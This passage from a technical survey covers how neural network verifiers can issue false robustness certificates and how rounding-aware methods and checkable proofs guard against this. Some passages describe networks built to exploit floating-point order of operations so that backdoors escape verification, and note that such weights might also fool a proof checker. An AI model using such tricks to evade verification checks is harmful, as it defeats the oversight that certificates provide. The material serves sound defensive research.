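The worst-case margin at such a radius can be very small. Suppose the exact radius is 0.01 and the margin falls by 1 for each unit of distance. At 0.9999 times the exact radius, another setting they used, the worst-case margin is 10^-6. That equals Gurobi's default tolerance, so a solver with this tolerance may count two classes as tied when the right class is still ahead.

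False counterexamples are easy to refute, but until someone does so they can deny a certificate to a network that deserves one.

Kaulen and colleagues found that in the 2025 competition, rounding could make the same counterexample violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. They therefore scored the competition twice, once with a strict check for violations and once with a tolerance of 10^-6. The tolerance made more counterexamples valid, so more certificates counted as wrong. NNV's penalties rose from 0 to 19, NeuralSAT's from 5 to 17 and PyRAT's from 0 to 2, while α,β-CROWN had none under either rule. NNV and nnenum swapped places in the ranking.

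### A check that kept only its last result

Robust instances can't reveal false certificates, because any certificate of robustness for them is true. Troxell and colleagues therefore also tested verifiers at radii larger than the exact robustness radius, where a counterexample must exist. One widely used verifier still certified some of these instances as robust.

The error was in how the tool combined its results. A classifier of handwritten digits has nine wrong classes for each image, and the property is violated if any of them can beat the right class somewhere in the region. The verifier therefore has to check each wrong class, and the property holds only if all nine checks find no violation. The tool's MILP step instead appeared to return the result of whichever check ran last.

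Suppose the image is a 3, the network can mistake it only for an 8, and the tool checks the wrong classes in order. It finds that the network can output 8 but not 9, and returns "no violation". If the one possible mistake is equally likely to be any of the nine wrong classes, the tool checks it before the last class, and so misses the violation, in eight cases out of nine. Users who had switched off the optional MILP step were not affected.

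The developers quickly reviewed and accepted a short fix. The tool now reports a violation as soon as it finds one, returns "unknown" if any question is unresolved, and issues a certificate only when every answer is no. Troxell and colleagues withhold the tool's name because their paper was under anonymous review, so readers can't tell which earlier certificates to distrust.

SoundnessBench could not have found this bug, because its networks have only two classes and so the verifier has only one property to check. On ordinary benchmarks, an attack probably finds most violations before the MILP step runs. A radius just above the exact one leaves violations only near the edge of the region, where an attack is more likely to miss them.

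### Shrinking a failing network

A false certificate shows that a verifier has a bug but not where the bug is. The network that exposed it may have thousands of neurons, and the verifier may have performed millions of steps. *DelBugV* (Elsaleh and Katz, 2023) automates part of the search with delta debugging, a standard technique for shrinking an input that makes a program fail.

A delta debugging program removes a piece of the failing case, such as a layer or a group of neurons, and runs the verifier again. If the verifier still gives a wrong answer, the program keeps the smaller network. If not, it puts the piece back and tries another. It stops when no further removal preserves the error.

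Removing a layer changes what the network computes, so the correct answer may also change. DelBugV therefore normally needs a second, correct verifier to tell whether the first one is still wrong. Elsaleh and Katz say the faulty verifier alone is sometimes enough. When the error is a false counterexample, for instance, running the smaller network on the reported input exposes it.

DelBugV shrank many of the failing cases from four verifiers that had given wrong answers in the 2021 competition, some by as much as 99%. A small case can make the cause obvious. If only one average pooling layer with unequal kernel size and stride remained, a developer would know which function to read. Delta debugging can start only after someone has found a wrong answer, so it complements test networks but cannot replace them.

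### Wrong rules and wrong code

A verifier based on bound propagation needs a rule for each kind of layer that computes bounds on the layer's output from bounds on its input. If a rule is wrong, every program that follows it will be unsound, however carefully it was written. A program can also apply a correct rule incorrectly. Testing a verifier can find both kinds of error but may not show which one occurred, whereas a mathematical proof can rule out a wrong rule.

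The ReLU rule from the first section is a good example. For a sum z between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the rule states that

max(z, 0) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The rule max(z, 0) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) holds when z ≤ 0 because the left side is 0 and the right side is not negative. If z is positive, multiplying both sides by u − l and subtracting leaves l(z − u) ≥ 0, which is true because neither factor is positive. If a programmer forgot the "− l" in the numerator, the rule would become max(z, 0) ≤ uz/(u − l). With l = −4, u = 4 and z = 4, this gives 4 ≤ 2, which is false. A computer can search automatically for numbers that break a rule, or prove that none exist.

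*ConstraintFlow* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2024) introduces a small programming language for writing rules of this kind. A rule that takes thousands of lines in existing libraries takes a few tens of lines in this language, and a program automatically checks that the rule's limits always contain the true values. The original check covered networks of any design up to a fixed size and took a few minutes.

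*Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) extends this work with ProveSound, a procedure that either proves a rule correct or finds a bug in it. ProveSound reasons about a symbolic network, so a single proof covers networks with any number of layers, each with millions of weights. The paper applies it to both existing and new rules. It helps most with new, tighter rules, because a tighter limit leaves less room for a mistake in the algebra.

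A proved rule would not have prevented the bugs described above. The averaging rule in auto_LiRPA was correct for windows that sit side by side, but the code applied it to other layers. The tool that kept only its last answer may have computed every answer correctly. Marabou's errors probably came from its use of an outside solver. ProveSound checks rules written in ConstraintFlow, but popular verifiers run separate code written for speed on graphics processors, and a programmer can make a mistake when translating a rule into that code. An algebraic proof like the one for the ReLU rule also treats l, u and z as exact numbers, so it holds for a verifier's calculations only if the code rounds every limit in the safe direction.

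## Verifiers that account for rounding

A verifier can guard against its own rounding errors by rounding every bound in the safe direction, but a certificate for the deployed network must also cover the rounding in that network. In 2020, Jia and Rinard concluded that users had few ways to get sound results, especially if they ran the network with accelerated software. Researchers have since tried bounding the rounding error, making solvers safe against it, verifying the program that runs the network, and avoiding most rounding by computing with integers.

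### Limits that round outwards

No 64-bit floating-point number equals 0.1. A verifier that uses outward rounding replaces 0.1 with the nearest 64-bit numbers below and above it, then calculates with such pairs. To add two pairs, it adds the lower limits and rounds down, then adds the upper limits and rounds up. To multiply them, it computes all four products of the limits, then rounds the smallest down and the largest up.

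In the earlier example, the computer keeps three significant digits, the weights are 0.777 and 2.22, and the input is 1.55. The first product is 1.20435, so the limits are 1.20 and 1.21. Multiplying these by 2.22 gives 2.664 and 2.6862, which round outwards to 2.66 and 2.69. The exact answer, about 2.674, and the deployed network's answer, 2.66, both lie within these limits, as the method guarantees.

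This protection can be slow, because a verifier that changes the processor's rounding direction for every limit loses much of its speed. Tsao and Talbot point out that PyTorch does not let a program control the rounding direction, so PyRAT guarantees floating-point soundness on an ordinary processor but not on a graphics processor. A faster method is to round normally and then move each limit outwards to the next floating-point number. This is safe, barring overflow, because normal rounding errs by at most half the gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers, but it makes the interval a little wider.

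As the sum of 1, 1 and 2^53 showed earlier, outward rounding can miss the deployed network's result if the machine adds the numbers in a different order from the verifier. Szász (2026), in *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*, shows that for this sum, starting with 2^53 gives the verifier bounds of 2^53 and 2^53 + 4, which contain the machine's result for every order.

### An error bound for any order

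A verifier that doesn't know the order can add an allowance that is large enough for all of them. The standard allowance starts from the rule that, barring overflow, a rounded addition returns the exact sum multiplied by 1 + δ, where δ is at most the unit roundoff u in size. For three numbers, the machine computes

((a + b)(1 + δ₁) + c)(1 + δ₂) = a(1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂) + b(1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂) + c(1 + δ₂).

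Each number picks up one factor for every addition it passes through. Adding n numbers takes n − 1 additions, so no number picks up more than n − 1 factors, however the machine groups them. The product of n − 1 such factors differs from 1 by at most (n − 1)u/(1 − (n − 1)u), which gives

|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ (n − 1)u/(1 − (n − 1)u) × (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|).

*TAO* derives this bound for adding from left to right, but the counting argument works for any grouping. The bound requires (n − 1)u to be less than 1, so in 16-bit arithmetic, where u is 2^-11, it doesn't apply to sums of more than 2,048 terms.

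The Order3 detector adds 512 ones, 2^53 and −2^53 in 64-bit arithmetic. The exact sum is 512. Here n is 514, the absolute values add up to about 2^54 and u is 2^-53, so the bound is about 513 × 2 = 1,026. A machine that starts with 2^53 and adds the ones one at a time returns 0, an error of 512. A machine that first adds the ones in groups of three returns 682, which is too high, because 2^53 + 3 rounds to 2^53 + 4 and each later group is rounded up in the same way.

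Both results lie well inside the bound's interval of about −514 to 1,538. A verifier using this interval could not rule out a detector output of 0, so it would not certify the network. All ten verifier configurations that Szász and colleagues tested missed this backdoor.

The resulting interval is much wider than the rounding errors that usually occur. Suppose an ordinary neuron adds 784 products whose absolute values total 50. The allowance for rounding is about 0.0023 in 32-bit arithmetic and about 4 × 10^-12 in 64-bit arithmetic. The 64-bit allowance is negligible. The 32-bit allowance is small for one neuron, but such allowances compound through the layers, as they did in DeepPoly.

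Knowing more about the machine makes the allowance smaller. If a library always adds neighbouring pairs, then adds neighbouring pairs of those sums, and so on, each of the 514 numbers passes through only ten additions, and the bound falls from 1,026 to about 20. The certificate then depends on the library adding in that order.

*TAO* also derives a bound that holds with high probability. Such bounds assume that rounding errors behave randomly and partly cancel. A hostile designer can give all the errors the same sign, as happens when a machine starts Order3 with 2^53 and rounds away every 1 it adds. A certificate that must hold against such a designer therefore needs the worst-case bound.

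### What the error bound leaves out

The bound applies only to programs that compute this sum, in any order. Winograd's method computes different sums. With the filter weights g₀ = 1, g₁ = 0 and g₂ = 0 and the inputs d₀ = 0.1, d₁ = 0 and d₂ = 1,000, the first output should be 0.1. Direct convolution adds 0.1, 0 and 0, and the bound for that sum in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10^-8. Winograd's method computes (0.1 − 1,000) + 500 + 500. The subtraction rounds to −999.9000244 and the output is 0.0999756, so the error is more than a thousand times the bound. A verifier can derive a separate bound for Winograd's method, but it first needs the information that the library uses that method.

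Overflow also breaks the rule that each error is small relative to its result. The largest finite 16-bit floating-point number is 65,504. If a machine computes 60,000 + 10,000 − 60,000 in that format, the first addition gives infinity, and so does the whole sum, instead of 10,000. Adding in a different order avoids the problem, so a verifier has to check that no partial sum can overflow in any order. Murray's repaired certifier, described earlier, includes a check of this kind at every layer.

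Very small products need a separate error allowance because numbers very close to zero are stored with fewer significant digits. In 32-bit arithmetic with standard rounding, this allowance is about 2^-150 per product. Murray calculates that if software replaces such numbers with zero, the allowance rises to 2^-126 and applies to additions too. Both allowances are far too small to matter unless a later layer multiplies them by an enormous weight.

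Many accelerators round less than the bound assumes, because they multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in 32-bit arithmetic. Murray leaves modelling this to future work, and says it would bring sound certification to the formats where rounding error is largest.

### Safe bounds from an unsafe solver

Error bounds help bound propagation directly, but a complete verifier also needs a search, and most complete verifiers have relied on a solver that itself rounds. In 2004, Arnold Neumaier and Oleg Shcherbina showed how to get a correct bound from such a solver. They also gave a small MILP problem, with small whole-number coefficients, on which many leading solvers of the time failed.

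Their method treats the solver's answer as a hint. Along with its solution, a linear solver returns a multiplier for each constraint. Multiplying each constraint by its multiplier and adding the results gives a bound on the quantity of interest. For the toy network from the first section, the constraints are p ≤ s/2 + 2 and q ≤ −s/2 + 2. The best multipliers are both 1, which gives p + q ≤ 4 and so y ≥ −4.

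Suppose the solver makes a large error and returns 1.001 and 0.999. The weighted sum of the constraints is then

1.001p + 0.999q ≤ 0.001s + 4.

This is still true, because multiplying a true inequality by any positive number keeps it true. Subtracting 0.001p from both sides and adding 0.001q gives

p + q ≤ 4 + 0.001s − 0.001p + 0.001q.

Since s ≤ 4, p ≥ 0 and q ≤ 4, the right side is at most 4.008. So y is at least −4.008, which still proves y > −5. The solver's error weakened the bound slightly but could not make it false. Only this last calculation needs outward rounding, and it takes little time.

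The method requires every variable to have known limits of reasonable size. In a network verifier, bound propagation supplies these limits if it rounds outwards. The verifier also needs a safe bound for each part of the search that the solver discards, and for each step that simplifies the problem beforehand. These are hard to get when a verifier passes the whole problem to a closed commercial program, as MIPVerify does with Gurobi. A verifier that runs its own branch and bound can apply the method more easily.

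Safe bounds throughout would have prevented MIPVerify's false certificates for the backdoored digit classifier, because those certificates were false for the real-valued network. They would not prevent a false certificate that arises only from rounding in the deployed network. For that, the constraints themselves must allow for rounding. One way is to replace the equation for a neuron's sum, z = w·x + b, with two inequalities,

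w·x + b − E ≤ z ≤ w·x + b + E,

where E is an error bound like the one above. The solver then searches over every value that a machine could compute.

Yang, Chen and colleagues presented FMIPVerify, a verifier of this general type, in *Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP* (2024). Murray reports that they tested it on images of digits and clothing shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels, with networks an order of magnitude smaller than his own, which have at least 216,000 parameters. An ordinary MNIST image has 16 times as many pixels. Wider limits also make more neurons unstable, so the method may be much harder to use on images of normal size.

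### Searching with intervals

Tsao and Talbot use a constraint solver instead of MILP. Their program, JET, which they presented at a workshop in Lisbon in July 2026, runs on a graphics processor and uses outward rounding throughout. It gives every neuron an interval and narrows these intervals by working both forwards and backwards through the network.

The backward step can replace some splitting. On the toy network, forward propagation gives limits of 0 and 4 for both p and q, which don't prove y > −5. JET also adds the condition for a violation, p + q ≥ 5. Since p and q are each at most 4, both must be at least 1. But p ≥ 1 requires s ≥ 1, and q ≥ 1 requires s ≤ −1. No value of s satisfies both, so the property holds. If the intervals are inconclusive, JET splits the input region, tests the midpoint of each part and repeats. If a part becomes narrower than 10^-6 without a decision, the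 final answer can be "unknown".

Tsao and Talbot compared JET with four other verifiers on nine of the 100 SAT ReLU instances from the 2025 competition, with a limit of five minutes each. They switched off the attacks that some verifiers run first, to test only the proof methods.

| Verifier | Correct | False certificates | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, ordinary processor | 0 | 2 | 7 |
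| α,β-CROWN, graphics processor | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| NeuralSAT, both | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT, ordinary processor | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| PyRAT, graphics processor | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Marabou, ordinary processor | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| JET, both | 2 | 0 | 7 |

JET made no mistakes, but its two correct answers were both counterexamples. It certified no networks, so the test does not show whether JET can prove anything about a network of useful size. PyRAT's results show the drawback of outward rounding most clearly. PyRAT solved one instance in nine with outward rounding, but it issued false certificates for two networks when it ran on the graphics processor without it.

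Tsao and Talbot attribute the wrong verdicts to floating-point error, but they do not trace each one to a particular calculation. These puzzles are unusually sensitive to rounding. With the formulas given earlier, a violation requires the first output to reach its maximum of 1 and the second to fall to its minimum of 0, so violations are isolated points exactly on the boundary. An error in the last digit of a limit could remove them, and so could code that treats a tie as safe. The results don't show that these verifiers make similar mistakes when a violation is larger.

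JET's certificates, if it issued any, would also cover only the real-valued network. Suppose a deployed network computes 2^53 + 1 and rounds it to 2^53, and the property fails whenever the result is at most 2^53. JET's equations describe the exact sum, so they allow a failure only if the second term is at most 0. That term is 1, so JET would rule out a failure that occurs on the machine.

The University of Szeged group that proved the results about the order of operations has announced two verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic. In slides dated 11 February 2026, Szász writes that the verifiers use an algorithm that handles the effects of the order of operations, and that they alone can bound the errors that the group's detector networks exploit. He gives no test results and says a paper is in preparation. The new tools can plausibly bound these errors, since even the simple bound above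 covers Order3. It is less certain that no other tool can, because the error terms in Murray's certifier also grow with the size of the weights. Producing bounds narrow enough to certify ordinary networks will be harder than bounding these errors.

### Verifying the program that runs the network

A more direct approach is to verify the network's code itself. Unlike a file of layers and weights, a C program specifies the number format and the order of every addition. Engineers already use software verifiers to find bugs in ordinary C code or prove that there are none. In principle, these tools can also check a network's code, including its rounding.

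*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, by Manino and four colleagues, tests how well software verifiers check neural network code that uses floating-point arithmetic. Their benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, contains 912 C programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks of 170,000 parameters. The property to be verified is known to hold for 450 of the programs and to fail for the other 462.

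Such a verifier can detect that SoftSign, the activation function mentioned earlier, sometimes decreases in 32-bit arithmetic when its input increases. SoftSign computes x/(1 + |x|), which rises with x in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, SoftSign(15) is exactly 15/16, or 0.9375. The third 32-bit number above 15 is about 15.0000029. Adding 1 to it gives a value halfway between two 32-bit numbers, because they are twice as far apart just above 16 as just below it, and the sum rounds up. The numerator has therefore grown by three steps and the denominator by four steps of the same size, so the quotient falls to about 0.93749994.

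A verifier that assumes exact real arithmetic would certify that SoftSign never decreases as its input increases. To find the correct answers for such functions, Manino and colleagues tested every possible 32-bit input. That is feasible for a single input number but not for a whole network, so they built most of their networks to have a known answer, in some cases using methods from the previous section.

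They translated the remaining networks from the neural network competition into C. They dropped two of the 208 properties with reported violations because none of the reported inputs violated those properties in the C version. This is a rare measurement of how often translating a real-valued network into code changes an answer in a public benchmark. For the 125 properties in this group that should hold, they had to rely on the competition's verifiers, so a few of these expected answers could be wrong.

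### What eight software verifiers achieved

The eight verifiers compete regularly in SV-COMP, the annual competition for software verification. Manino and colleagues ran the 2024 versions with settings chosen by the tools' developers and allowed 15 minutes of processor time per program. In the table, a false alarm is a reported violation that does not exist.

| Tool | True certificates | Real violations found | False certificates | False alarms | No verdict |
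|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2LS | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| CBMC | 66 | 305 | 0 | 121 | 420 |
| CPAChecker | 18 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| DIVINE | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 903 |
| ESBMC | 76 | 86 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| PeSCo | 24 | 25 | 10 | 0 | 853 |
| Pinaka | 44 | 71 | 0 | 82 | 715 |
| UAutomizer | 9 | 27 | 0 | 12 | 864 |

On average, a tool solved 11% of the programs correctly and gave a wrong verdict on 3%. When the tools did give a verdict, it was wrong 22% of the time (225 of 1,018). But 215 of the wrong verdicts were false alarms, which waste an engineer's time without making an unsafe network look safe.

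PeSCo issued all ten false certificates, all for SAT ReLU networks, and solved none of the other networks in that category. The ten false certificates make up 4% of the 265 that the eight tools issued and 29% of PeSCo's own. Tools that model rounding can therefore still be unsound because of bugs.

Many of the false alarms came from mathematical functions such as the exponential. The C language leaves their exact results to each library, and a verifier without a function's code may have to assume that the function can return almost anything. When Manino and colleagues supplied the code from MUSL, a small library, nearly all of CBMC's and Pinaka's wrong verdicts on the 180 affected programs disappeared, with little change in their correct ones. With the same code, CPAChecker and PeSCo gave verdicts more often, but most of their verdicts were wrong.

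Size was a larger obstacle. The tools solved an average of 42% of the programs that contain a single layer, but under 10% in every category of complete networks. Of the 296 programs taken from reinforcement learning, CBMC solved 80 and the other seven tools solved none. No tool solved any of the 35 networks that estimate probability densities. ESBMC, the most successful tool that gave no wrong verdicts, solved 16 of the 108 programs in another category, and ten of those had the smallest layers, with four neurons each.

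All five researchers help to develop ESBMC, though they say they made no changes to it for this study. They also tested its older versions. The 2023 version gave up to 295 wrong verdicts on the same benchmark because of an error in an algorithm unrelated to neural networks. Nobody noticed the error until the first version of NeuroCodeBench exposed it. The 2024 version gave no wrong verdicts. The 2025 version solved more programs, 231, but gave ten wrong verdicts. The 2026 version gave none but solved only 114 programs.

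Even a sound software verifier would still rely on some assumptions. The compiler must keep the order of operations in the C code, but common settings for speed allow it to change that order. The mathematical library on the device must be the one the verifier analysed. These conditions are realistic for small networks on microcontrollers, the setting the benchmark's code comes from, but much harder to meet for a network that runs on a graphics processor through a closed library.

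### Networks that compute with whole numbers

A designer can also choose a network that rounds less. An 8-bit network adds whole numbers, so the order of addition doesn't change the result as long as no total becomes too large to store. A certificate for such a network can cover every machine that follows the same rules, without allowing for rounding error in each addition.

These networks still round between layers. Each neuron's total can be in the millions, and the program has to scale it down to fit into 8 bits again. For example, multiplying a total of 1,000 by 0.0025 gives 2.5, which one rounding rule turns into 2 and another into 3. The verifier must model the exact rule the software uses. This is much easier than modelling every possible order of a long sum, because each neuron rounds once, in a known place.

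*QVIP* (2022) reports that verification results can differ between a real-valued network and its quantised version, which is converted to whole numbers. Mistry, Saha and Biswas therefore encode the exact bit-level behaviour of the quantised network as a mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) problem in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*.

Rounding between layers makes the search harder. A ReLU is either on or off, while a rounded output can take up to 256 values. The encoding can represent that output as an integer variable within 1/2 of the scaled total. Fixing every ReLU as on or off no longer leaves a linear program, because these integer variables remain. Progress has come partly from reusing methods developed for ordinary networks. In *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined bound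 propagation with gradient-based search, and report verifying larger networks than earlier methods could.

Binarised networks go further by restricting every weight and every neuron's output to +1 or −1. A neuron with the weights +1, −1, +1 and the inputs −1, −1, +1 adds up −1 + 1 + 1 = 1 and outputs +1, the sign of the sum. A sum of n such terms is a whole number between −n and n. Even 32-bit floating-point arithmetic represents these sums exactly for up to 16 million terms, so the number format and the order of operations don't affect the result.

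Verification is still hard when there is no rounding in the network. *On integer programming for the binarized neural network verification problem* (2025) describes an earlier method that finds counterexamples but can never certify that none exist. The paper's own method works forwards from the first layer and is strongest at issuing certificates. Such methods use MILP solvers, which still round internally. Solvers failed on Neumaier and Shcherbina's example even though it contained only small whole numbers, so a verifier for binarised networks also needs safe bounds.

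Binarised networks are also usually less accurate than ordinary ones. Many designs keep ordinary arithmetic in the first layer, which reads the pixels, or in the steps that rescale values between layers. A certificate for such a network has to account for rounding there.

A certificate for the original network may still be usable after the network is quantised. *Parallel Verification for delta-Equivalence of Neural Network Quantization* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses many processors in parallel to prove that a quantised network stays close to the real-valued original. If no score changes by more than δ anywhere in the region, the margin changes by at most 2δ, so a certificate with a margin larger than 2δ still holds. This cannot work for an image whose predicted class changes when the network is quantised, as happened to some images in Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra's tests.

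## Proofs that an independent program can check

Outward rounding and error bounds make a certificate more reliable only if the verifier's code applies them correctly, and the user cannot tell whether it does. PeSCo, for example, models rounding but still issued ten false certificates. Tobler and colleagues could prove their certifier correct because it is a short program, but full verifiers are too complex to prove correct in this way.

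Developers of general logic solvers faced the same problem earlier. They made the solver write out a proof with each result, and a separate, much simpler program, the proof checker, checks whether the proof is valid. A solver with a bug may still reach a wrong answer, but it cannot give a valid proof of it, so a correct checker will reject the result. The user then has to trust the checker instead of the solver.

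### Adding up to a contradiction

Suppose a solver reports that no numbers x and y satisfy all three of these constraints:

x ≤ 1, y ≤ 1, x + y ≥ 3.

Suppose a solver reports that no x and y satisfy x ≤ 1, y ≤ 1 and x + y ≥ 3. Its evidence can be one multiplier for each constraint, here 1, 1 and 1. The third constraint is the same as −x − y ≤ −3. Adding the three inequalities gives 0 ≤ −1, which is false, so no such x and y exist. The checker only has to multiply, add and compare, which it can do in exact arithmetic. It doesn't matter how the solver found the multipliers.

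Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution, so a solver that correctly reports no solution can always support its answer with them. The checker relies only on the easy half of the lemma, that multiplying true inequalities by non-negative numbers and adding them up gives another true inequality.

Rounding may change the multipliers slightly, so that the variables no longer cancel exactly. The checker can use known limits on every variable to bound the resulting error, as in Neumaier and Shcherbina's safe bounds.

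In 2022, Isac and colleagues built these limits into a version of the lemma for network verifiers. The weighted sums in the network become equations with zero on one side, and the proof lists one multiplier per equation. Adding up the multiplied equations gives an expression that must equal zero. The checker computes the largest value the expression can take, using each variable's upper limit where its coefficient is positive and its lower limit where it is negative. If this value is below zero, the equations have no solution within the limits.

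For the toy network from the first section, let t = −s be the sum that enters the neuron q. The equations are

x₁ + x₂ − s = 0, s + t = 0, p + q + y = 0.

The verifier searches for a violation, so it adds the limit y ≤ −5. Both p and q lie between 0 and 4, so the largest value of p + q + y is 4 + 4 − 5 = 3. This is not negative, so the third equation alone does not rule out a violation.

### A tree of cases

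Farkas' lemma covers only linear constraints, and a ReLU is not linear. The verifier Marabou therefore splits on one neuron at a time until the linear constraints in every remaining case contradict each other. Isac and colleagues represent this search as a tree. Each branching point records the neuron that Marabou split on, and each leaf holds the multipliers that prove one contradiction.

The toy network needs only one split, on p. If p is off, then p = 0, and the largest value of p + q + y falls to 0 + 4 − 5 = −1. The multipliers 0, 0 and 1 prove this leaf. If p is on, then s ≥ 0, and the second equation gives t ≤ 0. Since q = max(t, 0), the upper limit of q drops from 4 to 0. The largest value is now 4 + 0 − 5 = −1, and the same multipliers prove this leaf too.

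The step from t ≤ 0 to q ≤ 0 uses the ReLU, so multipliers alone cannot justify it. Isac and colleagues store such a step as a lemma containing the new limit, the multipliers that prove the old one, and the name of the rule that connects them. The checker accepts only rules from a fixed list.

Marabou also tightens limits using the equations alone, often thousands of times in one run, and most of these changes never matter. Isac and colleagues keep one list of multipliers for each variable's current lower limit and one for its upper limit, rather than saving a proof of every change. When Marabou tightens a limit, it updates that limit's list so that the multipliers derive the new limit directly from the limits that held at the start or that a split introduced.

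The program checks a finished proof by confirming that the top of the proof tree matches the question, that each split covers both states of a neuron in the network, that each lemma follows a permitted rule, and that each leaf gives a negative total. It does not search, and its calculations are more stable because it never divides.

### Results on the collision-avoidance networks

Isac and colleagues added proof production to Marabou and tested four properties on each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Marabou certified the property in 113 of the 180 cases. The proofs had over 1.46 million leaves in total, and the check failed on 77 of them, about one in 19,000. These failures were spread over 16 proofs, so the other 97 (86%) checked completely.

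A failed leaf means that the evidence is faulty, but the property may still be true. The checker therefore passes the constraints at that leaf to cvc5, a general logic solver that uses sound arithmetic. cvc5 confirmed all 77 contradictions, each in under 20 seconds, so the certificates' conclusions were right and rounding had probably spoiled the multipliers. Such solvers are very slow on whole networks, but a single leaf is a much easier problem. Users of the 16 certificates with failed leaves have to trust cvc5 as well, unless it also supplies a proof, which could replace the faulty part.

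Producing proofs added 5.7% to Marabou's running time on average, and checking a proof usually took less time than finding it. The 5.7% understates the slowdown compared with the full version of Marabou, because Isac and colleagues had switched off the parts that could not yet produce proofs, some of which make it faster.

One unsupported part of Marabou was left switched on, the step that simplifies the problem before the search. The proof starts only after this step, so if the simplification wrongly removed a neuron, the certificate could be false even though the proof was flawless. MIPVerify may have missed the backdoor in the digit classifier because of an error in its own simplification step.

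### A checker with a proof of its own

The first checker for Marabou's proofs was part of Marabou itself. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that it is written in C++ and calculates in floating-point arithmetic, so it can make the same kind of error as the verifier. Suppose the total at a leaf is

2^53 + 1 − 2^53 − 0.5.

The exact value is 0.5, which is not negative, so the leaf proves nothing. But 64-bit arithmetic, working from left to right, loses the 1 to rounding and gives −0.5, so the checker accepts the leaf. A designer who used weights of this size to fool the verifier might therefore fool the checker too.

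*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2025) describes a new checker written in Imandra, a programming language combined with a proof assistant. Imandra can both run a program and prove theorems about it, so the proofs apply to the code that runs. It calculates with exact numbers of any length. A floating-point multiplier is itself an exact number, so the checker can use Marabou's multipliers unchanged and add up the leaf without rounding. If Marabou's rounding errors leave the exact total zero or positive, the checker rejects the leaf.

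Their main theorem is that if the checker accepts a tree for a given set of equations, limits and ReLU constraints, then no values of the variables satisfy them all. The proof works upwards from the leaves. At a leaf, the easy half of Farkas' lemma shows that there is no solution. At a branching point, Imandra proves that any solution must also solve one of the two cases, so if neither case has a solution, the problem has none. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version, which had a machine-checked proof for the leaves and for some facts about the splits, but not for the complete checker.

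The checker was tested on two sets of small networks, one that predicts collisions between vehicles (137 ReLUs) and one that steers a robot (32 ReLUs). Of the 506 proofs, 50 were left out because they were 5 megabytes or larger.

| | Vehicle collisions | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs checked | 276 | 180 |
| Proofs rejected | 0 | 0 |
| Average time for Marabou to find the proof | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
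| Average time for Marabou's own checker | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Average time for the Imandra checker | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

The Imandra checker took between 4.5 and 5 times as long as Marabou took to solve the problem, and hundreds or thousands of times as long as the C++ checker. Desmartin and colleagues attribute the slowness to exact arithmetic and to data structures chosen to make proofs easy. They expect better data structures to make the checker much faster, since most entries in these equations are zero.

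The new checker rejected nothing, but this is weak evidence about the C++ checker. Nobody designed these networks to provoke rounding errors, and they are smaller than the ACAS Xu networks, on which 77 leaves had failed.

The theorem also leaves out the ReLU lemmas, which Marabou needs to handle larger networks. The checker contains code for them, but Desmartin and colleagues had not yet proved that code correct, and they switched the lemmas off in Marabou for the tests.

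Marabou's proofs cover ReLUs and other functions made of straight pieces, but not curved functions such as tanh or the softmax in transformers. The 2023 version of Marabou issued the false certificates described earlier for networks with these curved functions, so proof production could not have caught the verifier's worst known errors. A user who insisted on a proof would still have rejected those certificates, because Marabou could not have supplied proofs for them.

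### Making the proofs smaller

Proofs can be very large. In a 2025 paper on shrinking them, Isac and colleagues report that an average ACAS Xu proof contained about 302,000 lists of multipliers. Each list has one entry per equation, roughly 600 for these networks, so storing every entry as a 64-bit number would take about 1.5 gigabytes per proof. Marabou ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 questions when limited to 16 gigabytes.

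Most of this material is unnecessary, because Marabou records a lemma whenever it tightens a limit through a ReLU, and many of these limits play no part in any contradiction. The new method starts from a leaf and finds which limits the leaf's total uses. If a lemma supplied one of them, the method keeps that lemma and examines its proof in the same way. Once Marabou has finished the part of the search where a lemma applies, the method deletes the lemma if nothing has used it. On ACAS Xu, this step alone removed 80% of the lists.

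A second step removes lemmas that a leaf doesn't need, since many totals are further below zero than they have to be. Suppose a leaf has a total of −2 and uses three lemmas, which lowered the total by 0.5, 0.6 and 3. Without the first two, the total would be −0.9, which is still negative, so the leaf needs only the third. Removing the lemmas with the smallest effects first leaves the fewest lemmas for that leaf. Isac and colleagues also tried a variant that first removes the lemmas that depend on the most others, since dropping one of those may make several more unnecessary.

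The table shows that variant's results on four of the six benchmarks, averaged over the questions that every version of the method solved.

| Benchmark | ReLUs per network | Lists before | Lists after | Checking time before | Checking time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot navigation | 32 | 25,550 | 8,027 | 0.32 s | 0.11 s |
| Sentence classifiers | 128 | 55,067 | 10,063 | 5.9 s | 1.0 s |
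| ACAS Xu | 300 | 302,021 | 53,145 | 66 s | 8 s |
| Handwritten digits | 1,750 | 49,202 | 11,550 | 1,633 s | 365 s |

The deletions usually made verification 7% to 20% slower, but they saved enough memory for Marabou to answer more questions. On ACAS Xu, the first step raised the number of certificates from 82 to 107. Marabou no longer ran out of memory on any question, although it ran out of time on 29.

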